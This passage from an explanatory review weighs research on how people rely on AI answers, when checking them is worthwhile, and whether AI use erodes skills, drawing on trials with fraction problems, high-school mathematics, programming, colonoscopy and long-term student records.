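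The better AI therefore saves a lot of time without reducing the number of errors people accept. Someone who checks every answer from the first AI misses 20% of its errors, or ten in every 1,000 answers. Someone who sensibly stops checking the second AI misses all of its errors, which is also ten in every 1,000. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, in which people choose whether to check and for how long. There, a better AI speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the number of errors left in it until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

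If errors also become harder to spot as they become rarer, checking saves even less time. If the chance of catching an error fell from 80% to 40%, a check of the second AI's answers would save only 0.4 minutes.

The size of the loss matters just as much, and a large loss can justify a check even when errors are very rare. Suppose the man who asked a chatbot about a text from his bank would lose money worth 50 hours of his work if he trusted a fake. If the chatbot is wrong about one such message in 100 and a call to the bank always reveals a fake, calling saves him 30 minutes of work on average and takes two minutes. He should call every time, especially if scammers are writing messages to get past chatbots, because the chatbot would be wrong about those more often.

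People can apply this rule sensibly and still cause harm, because the person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the loss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about programmers who review code written by AI. When the consequences of a missed fault feel remote, a quick skim is rational even for someone who means to be careful. In the example above, a worker who bears only a tenth of the 100-minute loss would see a benefit of 0.4 minutes and skip the check, although it is worth four minutes in total to the people affected.

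The rule also requires an error rate, which people seldom know. Suppose the man with the bank text has checked the chatbot forty times and found it right every time. He can then be 95% confident only that it is wrong less than about 7% of the time. To be equally sure that the rate is below the 2.5% dividing line, he would need about 119 correct answers in a row, all to the same kind of question. In Lijo's own example, where an error wastes ten hours and checking is worth the time only above an error rate of 0.85%, the same confidence would take 352 correct answers in a row.

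In principle, the AI could help by stating how confident it is in each answer, but someone would have to test whether that confidence matches how often it is right. *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows mathematically that such tests take more and more work as errors become rarer.

Underestimating an AI's error rate is worse than overestimating it. Lijo models an AI whose errors take five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to put right if they are missed. A worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth of the errors it really makes saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less, but loses 33.5 minutes per task overall once the time spent on the extra errors is included (provided the AI is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time). A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes, by checking too much. Lijo did not test the model on people.

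### A bias or a sensible policy?

One objection to the experiments is that they make a reasonable habit look like a bias. Following an AI that is usually right is a good policy, but it leads to errors when an experimenter makes the AI wrong on purpose. Marcoccia and colleagues agree that following AI advice is usually rational. They used wrong answers to rule out sensible reliance as an explanation, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

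But participants didn't know that the AI was bad. When the researchers tested newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the six film questions, all three got the one about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right about the rest. Someone used to those models had reason to expect good answers. Under the payment rule, participants could expect to gain money by answering if their chance of being right was above 50%, and paid participants with the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. They were wrong to believe the AI's answer, but given that belief, submitting it was a good bet.

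The puzzle experiment also supports the objection. If the AI is right half the time, the figures of 71.0% and 31.5% average about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people without AI. So people did no worse overall with an AI that was wrong half the time, and perhaps a little better. If they trusted it just as much, the AI would have to be wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles before they would be better off without it.

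Participants paid for accuracy consulted the AI less than unpaid participants and got more answers right. If people had followed the AI only because they thought it knew better, pay should have made them consult it at least as often. Some of the unpaid participants must therefore have been using it to save effort, and they could have done better without it. The cost-benefit account predicts this. It also fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people with pay and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers, though we can't tell from their experiment which of the two mattered.

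So people's reliance on AI can change, and they have some judgment that they don't always use. This is harder to call a failing when nothing was at stake. Someone taking an online survey about films, with no reward for being right, has little reason to think hard.

Yet payment recovered only part of the loss. Paid participants with the AI still got only a little over half as many answers right as paid participants without it. The rewards were small, and larger ones might have helped more. But even a large reward might not help people who believe the AI is probably right, because they would see no reason to doubt it.

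The older cockpit experiment is also hard to explain as purely rational behavior. Skitka's students followed most of the computer's wrong prompts, even though a glance at the gauges would have exposed them and taken little effort, even with a joystick to handle. Jones and colleagues found another hint that people prefer machines. In their fourth experiment, people relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time, and a good track record helped the AI more than it helped the humans. But the AI may also have argued better, so a preference for machines isn't the only explanation.

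If wrong beliefs about the AI are the main problem, telling people when it is wrong should help, and Jones and colleagues found that it did. Participants discussed five questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each chat, the always-right AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong AI 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right AI persuaded them 38% of the time, no better than the always-wrong AI at 48%.

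People had little to go on in telling the AI that was always right from the one that was always wrong. The first four chats covered questions they had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. Either AI would agree with them twice and disagree twice, so only someone who knew the answers could see the difference.

People generally relied on the AI at first and became more cautious only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. Outside the laboratory, that evidence may come late or never. The man with the bank text finds out when his money is gone, and someone who gets the wrong date for a battle may believe it for years.

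## Do people perform worse right after the AI is taken away?

In most of the experiments so far, people could still use the AI on the questions that researchers scored. Other researchers have taken the AI away before asking the scored questions.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu and colleagues, reports three such trials with 1,222 people in all. In the first, 354 people in the US worked through 15 fraction problems online, starting with one-step problems like 5/6 − 1/3 and moving on to two- and three-step ones. During the first 12 problems, 191 of them had a chat sidebar running OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem's solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone.

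Participants had been told that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. They could skip any problem and were paid the same no matter how many they solved.

The second trial repeated this with 667 people. The third gave 201 people SAT-style reading questions, five with the chatbot available and then three without it. In each trial, people who had used the AI solved fewer of the last three problems than people who had worked alone from the start:

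| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could solve enough by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) and only six of the 191 with the AI (3%). The AI group therefore kept weak solvers like those removed from the control group. If everyone the researchers dropped had failed all of the last three problems, both groups would have solved about 55% of those problems. That assumption is extreme,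 but it means the first experiment can't establish harm on its own.

In the second experiment, everyone did three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers dropped people who solved none of them. This time the researchers lost similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% with the AI and 12.9% without. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to six. That gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be anywhere from about one point to twelve. It was about the same among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% against 85%).

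The evidence that people gave up more often is less consistent. People who had used the AI skipped clearly more problems in the first and third experiments, but in the second, the better of the two fraction experiments, the difference was small enough to be chance. That experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that performance fell than that persistence did.

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it:

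| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved, last three problems | Skipped, last three problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst, and people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Because people chose how to use the AI, this comparison can't establish that answers are harmful or that hints are safe. Those who ignored the AI solved 89% of the last problems, while the control group, who also worked without it, solved 77%. Ignoring the AI can't have improved their fractions, so they were probably better at them, or more motivated, to begin with. The groups' scores on the three easy problems didn't differ detectably, but so few easy problems are a crude test of ability.

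In the two problem-solving studies in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who stayed mentally involved while using an AI did better alone afterward, but this design also can't show that their involvement was the reason.

### High-school mathematics

A trial at a high school in Turkey avoided this problem because the researchers decided how each class would practice. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) split nearly a thousand students into three groups. One used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, one used a tutor built on the same model, and one had only books and notes. The tutor had the solutions and a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer.

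An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The practice and the exam both counted toward their grades.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
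| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

(The figures for the AI groups add the estimated effect of each tool to the average for books and notes.)

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17% of the control group's score, or about five points out of 100. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

Bastani and colleagues think the harm more likely came from students relying on the plain chatbot for answers, and so practicing less, than from its mistakes. The chatbot was often wrong, unlike the one in the fraction experiments. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But the harm on an exam problem was not detectably greater when the chatbot's reasoning had failed more often on the matching practice problem. If the harm did come from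 reduced practice, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't remove it, and could even increase it by making copying more worthwhile.

Students who used the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) also found no correlation between how competent people felt after using an AI and how much they had learned. So people who feel fine without the chatbot may still be doing worse than if they had never used it.

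### Learning a programming library

Adults learning a skill for work can miss out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone could search the web and was told to work as fast as they could.

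Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who had not. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, though it is about 15% of the available points. The assistant users were not detectably faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, all 26 finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without the assistant ran out of time.

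The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin suggest that this is how they learned. Nobody in the study had known Trio before, so it measured a failure to acquire a skill rather than the "erosion" of skills that Shen and Tamkin also describe.

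Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant. Four people had it write all the code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%. Two had it write the code, then asked follow-up questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%, the highest of any group. Because the groups were so small and people chose their own approach, these results are useful for deciding what to test next but don't establish which approach works.

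The recordings were also used to catch cheating. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use AI and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use, but some may have ignored these instructions.

Cheating is also why *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had no group without AI. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. Students with the agent completed more of the game but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features with only the limited chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they started with more complete games. They did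 worse than chatbot students whose games had been equally complete. The study shows that it matters how much of the work an AI does, but it doesn't show how either group compares with people who have no AI.

### Trials that found no harm, or a gain

*Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) found no sign that using an AI had weakened people's own ability at a task. In the experiment, 189 people played a computer game for two eight-minute blocks, clicking to steer a square into moving targets worth different numbers of points. Some had an AI that suggested where to click next. People who lost the suggestions after the first block did worse than they had with them, but about as well as people who had never had them.

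With 48 people in each of those two groups, the experiment could have missed a small harm. Karny and colleagues also think the game may be unusual because it depends largely on quick perception, which leaves little thinking to hand over to the AI. They expect more harm in tasks that call for strategy. People who got AI suggestions also still had to make every move themselves, so they got nearly as much practice as everyone else.

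An AI can also leave people better off. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a mathematics study with 274 participants, people given help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people with no help. This is compatible with the fraction experiments because the control group there could learn from the correct solution, which it saw after every mistake. AI explanations can easily beat having no explanation, even if getting answers from an AI can be worse than trying a problem and then seeing how it is done.

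A trial with logic puzzles falls somewhere in between. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to put six objects in order using five clues. During a 20-minute middle phase, some participants could buy hints from a simulated AI, each revealing where one object belonged. The researchers randomly set the price of a hint at 0.1 or 0.18 points, and a solved puzzle earned one point.

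In the final phase, without the AI, all groups placed the same number of objects correctly. But people who'd had cheap hints averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who'd had no AI. People who'd had expensive hints averaged 87 seconds, so access to the AI did no detectable harm when the price discouraged people from using it. In an earlier experiment on logical reasoning, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) likewise found that heavy AI users fell behind comparable peers, while light users did about as well as similar people who used no AI.

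### Lost practice, lower motivation or a jolt

The simplest explanation for the harm is lost practice. In the second fraction experiment, the control group worked through 11 problems between the easy ones and the last three, while most of the AI group got the answers from a chatbot. One of the last three was an exact repeat of an earlier problem. People who had asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the last three than on the easy ones, while the control group scored one point higher. Since the last three were harder on the whole, the control group must have improved to score about the same.

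If lost practice is the whole explanation, the AI didn't damage anyone's ability, and people who spent those ten minutes watching television might have done just as badly. Testing this would require a third group that neither practices nor uses AI. Trattner recommends this as one of two comparisons, but none of these trials included it.

Liu and colleagues think that AI also lowers motivation. They suggest that once a chatbot has solved a few problems in seconds, solving one by hand feels slower and harder than before. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do. They cite skipping as evidence, treating it as a measure of persistence separate from ability. But people also skip problems they don't know how to solve, so missing out on practice would lead to more skipping too.

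Skipped problems counted as wrong, but skipping doesn't account for the whole difference. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they tried, and the control group solved about 83%. Some of the people who kept going may still have been trying less hard, but we can't tell from the scores.

Trials with something at stake are a better test, because participants have a reason to keep trying. Participants in the fraction experiments had nothing to gain from a right answer. The Turkish students' exam counted toward their grades, and the plain chatbot still harmed their scores. Wu and colleagues paid for each solved puzzle, and people who'd had cheap hints took longer but were just as accurate. People who had stopped caring would more likely be quick and careless. Lower motivation may contribute to the harm, but lost practice explains these two trials more easily.

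Losing a tool mid-task may also throw people off for a few minutes. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this in the second experiment by giving the control group a sidebar too and removing it at the same moment. It contained only solutions people had already seen, so losing it can't have felt much like losing a chatbot that answers everything. Three problems are also too few to show whether people recover.

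The school trial is more informative. Students with the hint-giving tutor lost a tool that had more than doubled their practice scores, yet they did as well on the exam as students who had lost nothing. If the jolt of losing the tool were the main cause of the harm, they should have been harmed most. In the experiment by Karny and colleagues, players who lost their suggestions did not fall behind either. A jolt may explain part of the small gap in the fraction experiments, but probably not the harm in general. In a chess training study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, a gap remained weeks after training, when any jolt would have passed.

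Apart from the chess study, these trials tested people within minutes or later in the same session, so they can't show lasting loss. The effect Liu and colleagues found could disappear after a few more fraction problems. They say they don't know whether it lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

### From fractions to checking claims

Solving fractions is a poor test of how well someone judges whether a claim is true. A person can rehearse the method for fractions in ten minutes, so ten minutes without practice makes a difference. The man with the bank text relies on knowledge he has built up over years, which he wouldn't lose by asking a chatbot about one message.

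The reading questions come closer to testing critical thinking. In one of them, a report claims that self-healing concrete could soon make highway bridges last longer, and a second text points out that the effect may depend on seawater. It takes critical thinking to work out the right answer, which is that the report is too optimistic. But the second text gives the reason for doubt, and the reader only has to choose among four options. The test also has only three questions, and two of them, about bus lanes and library fines, have almost the same structure and the same answer.

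Shen and Tamkin's participants fell furthest behind on questions about faulty code, which are more like checking an AI's work. The closest test of checking claims is the news study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, in which people judged new items alone straight after judging others with an AI. Their unassisted accuracy fell from one session to the next, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall the AI caused. The researchers suggest that tiredness may have played a part.

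If brief chatbot use does make people less willing to make an effort, that could affect checking more than a slight loss of skill would, because a check such as calling a bank takes more persistence than skill. But participants in all these trials were told to solve a problem or answer a question, so none measured whether people who have just used an AI are less likely to check something on their own initiative.

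## Does use over weeks or years weaken judgment?

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, which followed 67 American and British adults for four weeks, is the study that comes closest to testing for lasting change in how people judge claims.

### Four weeks of judging news

The participants did three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they saw four news headlines with pictures, two real and two made by an AI, and said which were real. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the right answer. Afterward they judged those four again, and then four new ones alone.

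| Part of the session | Accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same items, after discussing them with the chatbot | 21.3 higher than before the chat, averaged over the three sessions |
| New items, alone, just after the chat | 15.3 lower in week 4 than in week 0 |
| New items, alone, before the chat | 6.8 lower in week 4 than in week 0, which could be chance |

The 15-point fall got most of the attention. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline "compared to before the study started", but it was measured from the test after the first chat to the test after the last one. The fall was 6.8 points when measured from before anyone had used the chatbot, and the article doesn't mention that figure.

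When people took the test before the chat, they were fresh and had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. By the test after the chat, they had discussed each of four items with it for up to nine rounds, and may have been tired or still in the habit of letting it decide. Tiredness alone should have hurt as much in the first session as in the last, so it explains why the fall grew only if people tired of the exercise faster each time. That is quite possible, since they earned $8 a session plus $3 for finishing all three, and the exercise was probably duller the third time. The researchers think that short-term dependence or fatigue caused at least part of the fall, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

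However, judgment may still have weakened. On the test before the chat, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so a real loss of five or ten points would fit the data well.

The lack of a group without AI is a bigger problem than the uncertainty. Suppose another 67 people had judged the same items on the same days without seeing the chatbot. If their scores on the last test had also fallen by 15 points, the fall would not be due to the AI. If practice had instead raised their scores by five points, the AI would have made its users' scores about 20 points lower than they would otherwise have been. Without such a group, we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the AI, and the researchers list this among the study's limitations.

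Each test also had only four items, so a person could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The 15.3-point fall is about 0.6 of an item per person. Averaging over 67 people removes much of the effect of lucky guesses, but it doesn't correct the result if the items in week 4 were harder than those in week 0.

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from fake items, and each test had only two of those. Accuracy on them fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. If people had just started calling more items real, their accuracy on real items should have risen. So, whatever the reason, they seemed to get worse at telling real from fake in the tests after the chat.

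The paper also sorts participants by their written comments into five types, including 14 "dependency developers" who supposedly went from self-reliance to passivity. These labels deserve little weight because the paper uses the same quotation from one participant as an example of both a dependency developer and a "growing skeptic" who was pulling away from the AI.

*Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment by the same team. Its 80 participants went from about 60% correct to about 90% after discussing items with a chatbot. On new items without the chatbot, they were back at about 60%, so one session had neither measurably improved their ability to spot fakes nor made it worse.

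### Students who took up AI on their own

The largest long-term study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), is about schoolwork. It uses 30 months of homework and exam records for 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county. In June 2025, about 80% of the students reported that they had used generative AI and gave the month they started.

The researchers compared the change in each student's scores after that month with the change over the same period among students who never used AI. On a scale where 100 is the average before AI use, users' scores on monthly closed-book exams fell from about 100 to 80 within six months, while non-users' scores stayed near 100. The estimated effect is therefore a drop of about 20 points. Meanwhile, users' homework scores rose by 18%, and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45.

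This method gives the right answer only if users' scores would have kept pace with non-users' had they not started using AI. The two groups' scores were almost identical in the ten months before the users began, which supports this assumption. But something else may have happened to some students when they took up AI. In a comment on the study, the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who leave to find work elsewhere. Their child's grades might fall, and the child might turn to a chatbot for homework help, without the chatbot having caused the fall.

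Strömberg and colleagues reply that such large drops in scores are very rare without AI. Only five students' average scores fell by more than 20% over six months when they weren't using it, and such drops were also rare in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone in the county used AI. Family troubles could therefore inflate the estimate a little, but they probably don't explain most of it.

The size of the effect, 1.4 standard deviations, is harder to accept. The World Bank comment calls it extraordinarily large for education research. It is so large partly because a student's average over seven to nine subjects varies less than a score in one subject, so the same fall equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone the fall was 0.84 standard deviations, which is still large. The time students saved on homework was also only 5–6% of their weekly study time. The researchers suggest that students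 used the AI for other schoolwork too and then took in less during lessons, but they did not observe this.

Students who used AI more had larger losses, as one would expect if AI caused them. Those who reported up to an hour of use a week lost about 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost about 30%. After more than five months of use, 81% of users finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any non-user. The other users spent about as long on homework as non-users and did about as well as them on exams, although their earlier scores had been no better than average. They chose to spend that long, so this doesn't prove that longer homework would help the faster users.

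The entrance exams for high school and college cover several years of material, so they help to show whether students lost knowledge or never gained it. In June 2025, AI users scored about 7% lower on them than expected, roughly half the loss on that month's ordinary exams. The full loss of 18% to 24% appeared only among students who had used AI for two years or more. If AI had damaged what students already knew, their entrance scores should have dropped sooner. The slow decline is consistent with students keeping what they had learned before they used AI and missing much of what they were taught afterward.

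The harm shrank as use continued, whereas a steady erosion of the ability to think would have made it grow. Among students who started in October 2022, the loss on monthly exams fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% in mid-2025, perhaps because they or their teachers adapted.

Records from an American mathematics platform point the same way, and they don't rely on students' memories of when they started. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. On supervised placement tests, the odds of solving a word problem fell by 25% relative to a graph problem. A student who would have solved 60% of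 the word problems would, after that fall, solve about 53%.

On unsupervised tests, where students could still ask a chatbot, the odds rose by 85%. A worse curriculum or weaker students are unlikely to explain why the odds fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. But the 25% fall is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true figure could be from 2% to 44%. The researchers also didn't know which students had used AI.

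Both studies are about knowledge that students need before they can judge anything in the subject, and neither measures how well students judge a doubtful claim. The evidence of harm is fairly strong for teenagers who hand over most of their practice to AI.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Experienced adults are a better test of deskilling because they have a skill to lose. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had been practicing for an average of 27.6 years. The doctors used a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics installed an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it.

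In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, on days without the AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of more dangerous, advanced adenomas per patient didn't change, but these were rare.

The main weakness is that the patients changed as well. Poland suspended its national bowel-screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the freed capacity to examine people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer growths to find. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The gap stayed about the same after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but these account for only part of a patient's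 risk of having an adenoma.

The results from days when doctors used the AI make it more plausible that the patients had changed. Even with its help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which such tools raised detection by about eight percentage points, so equally skilled doctors with similar patients should have reached about 36%. Either the doctors had become much worse in three months, or fewer patients had adenomas.

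Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had also got used to it and did worse than normal when it was off. Comparing the clinics with similar ones that had no AI during the same months could have helped distinguish these explanations.

The loss was also uneven. Detection by the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while detection by the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Detection fell in all four clinics, and most in those that started with the highest rates. Good luck at the start could explain those larger falls, but then the clinics that started with low rates should have improved.

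Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably still knew what an adenoma looks like, since each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. The researchers guess that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a change in habit, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

### Workers who kept or gained skill

Two workplace studies found that people kept some of the benefit of AI when they later worked without it. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, an experiment by Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. Some of the lawyers, chosen at random, had an AI drafting assistant. After three months, the lawyers marked up a document without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers showed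 no average gain, even though the assistant had improved their drafts more than the seniors' while they were using it.

Access to the tool was randomized in this experiment, unlike in the colonoscopy study. Marking up a document is also closer to checking an AI's work than taking a mathematics exam is. The result suggests that three months of use need not harm people who already know their job. But the experiment covers one profession and one specialized tool, and 133 lawyers are too few to rule out a modest loss among the juniors.

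The other study followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, and according to Riva and colleagues they kept part of that gain during outages, when the suggestions stopped. The AI had learned from the chats of the company's best agents, so the agents who used it saw good replies all day. A chatbot that just states whether a message is fake gives its users less to learn from.

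### Delayed tests and brain activity

A few trials have tested students a week or more after a single period of study, with conflicting results. In a trial by Barcaui (2025), Brazilian business students studied a course on AI, some of them with unrestricted use of ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower on a retention test about six weeks later. A 2026 blog post, *the word permanent isnt in the paper*, objects to claims on social media that this damage is irreversible. The trial measured how much students retained from one course. Students who never learned the material properly would still not know it six weeks later, even if their ability to learn and judge were sound.

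In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and were still ahead a week later. Riva and colleagues add that the gain a week later was larger for students who had asked the AI to explain concepts than for those who had it write for them. The students chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

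The study that people most often cite for lasting damage, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), is weaker evidence than any of these. It recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. According to Strömberg and colleagues, people who wrote with ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and had more trouble recalling their own arguments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats these findings as "suggestive at most". It notes that the sample is small and that a published comment by Kohrs and colleagues (2026) documents problems with the study's analysis and reporting.

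Even a flawless version of the study would not answer the main question. People who have ChatGPT write part of an essay do less of the work, so we would expect less brain activity while they write. Using a calculator for long division would probably have a similar effect. To find evidence of harm, researchers would have to test the same people later, when they write or judge something on their own.

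### Do weaker thinkers choose AI?

Surveys cover more everyday use than experiments do, but they can't establish cause. In a survey of 666 people by Gerlich (2025), those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. Cognitive offloading (handing part of a mental task to an outside aid) statistically accounted for much of the link. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of 299 students by Choudhuri and colleagues, links trust in AI to more routine use, and routine use to less reflection, less need to understand and less critical thinking.

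The same pattern would appear if AI had no effect on anyone and weaker thinkers used it more. Suppose 500 strong thinkers average 80 on a test and 500 weaker thinkers average 60. Then 30% of the strong thinkers and 70% of the weaker ones become heavy AI users, and nobody's score changes.

| Invented example | Strong thinkers | Weaker thinkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI users | 150 | 350 | 66 |
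| Light AI users | 350 | 150 | 74 |

Among these people, those who dislike mental effort would offload more, use AI more and score lower, all because of a trait they had before chatbots existed. A survey would find that heavy users score eight points lower, which could be reported as evidence that AI erodes critical thinking. Offloading would also seem to explain the gap.

Gerlich's survey is also weak because it relied on people's own accounts of their critical thinking. A critique relayed by the University of Maine at Presque Isle adds that some questions meant to measure different things were nearly the same. If people are asked both whether they let AI think for them and whether they think for themselves, their answers will be related whatever effect AI has. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) improves on this by using a short reasoning test, but testing people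 once can't show whether reliance on AI or weaker reasoning came first.

Weaker thinkers may not be more likely to choose AI. In the Chinese county, students in the top third on earlier exams were slightly more likely to take up AI than those in the bottom third, and they started two to three months sooner. Lau and colleagues found that frequent users scored higher on their critical thinking scale. Whether AI users are stronger or weaker thinkers may depend on who has access and what they use it for, so neither a positive nor a negative correlation is enough to show cause and effect.

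### Pilots, maps and search engines

Older tools have had more time to weaken people's skills, and cockpit automation is the best-studied case. Trattner cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that the skills pilots seldom practiced had declined, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. Bainbridge had worried about manual control as well, but the mental skills matter more for AI. The study suggests that even trained professionals can get rusty at thinking tasks that a machine normally does for them, and that they need to practice those tasks in particular. Pilots who flew regularly still got worse at the parts they left to the computer.

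*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which people who habitually used GPS had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. But people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use GPS, so this may be another case of people with weaker skills choosing the tool. The same paper cites a review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That result is just as hard to interpret, because people whose memory is failing may stop using computers.

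The "Google effect" is the idea that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up. It comes from experiments that Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published in 2011. In one, people typed trivia into a computer and remembered it less well if they believed the computer had saved it. Attempts to replicate these findings have had mixed results. A large project in 2018 failed to reproduce a different experiment from the paper, in which hard questions seemed to make people think of computers. In 2021, Schooler and Storm found worse memory for saved information, but only when people had reason to trust that the computer would save it.

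Even if the effect is real, it reflects a choice about what to memorize. Someone who doesn't learn a phone number because it is in their phone can still memorize things. Similarly, someone who doesn't learn the signs of a fake bank message because a chatbot can spot them hasn't become less intelligent, but they will be easier to fool whenever the chatbot is wrong.

### A trial that could settle the question

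Trattner's protocol for testing AI fact-checkers fixes most of the problems in the four-week news study. It randomly assigns people to practice with one of two versions of the AI, practice without it, or do something unrelated for the same length of time. Everyone gets the same sets of claims, but the order varies from person to person so that no stage is harder than another.

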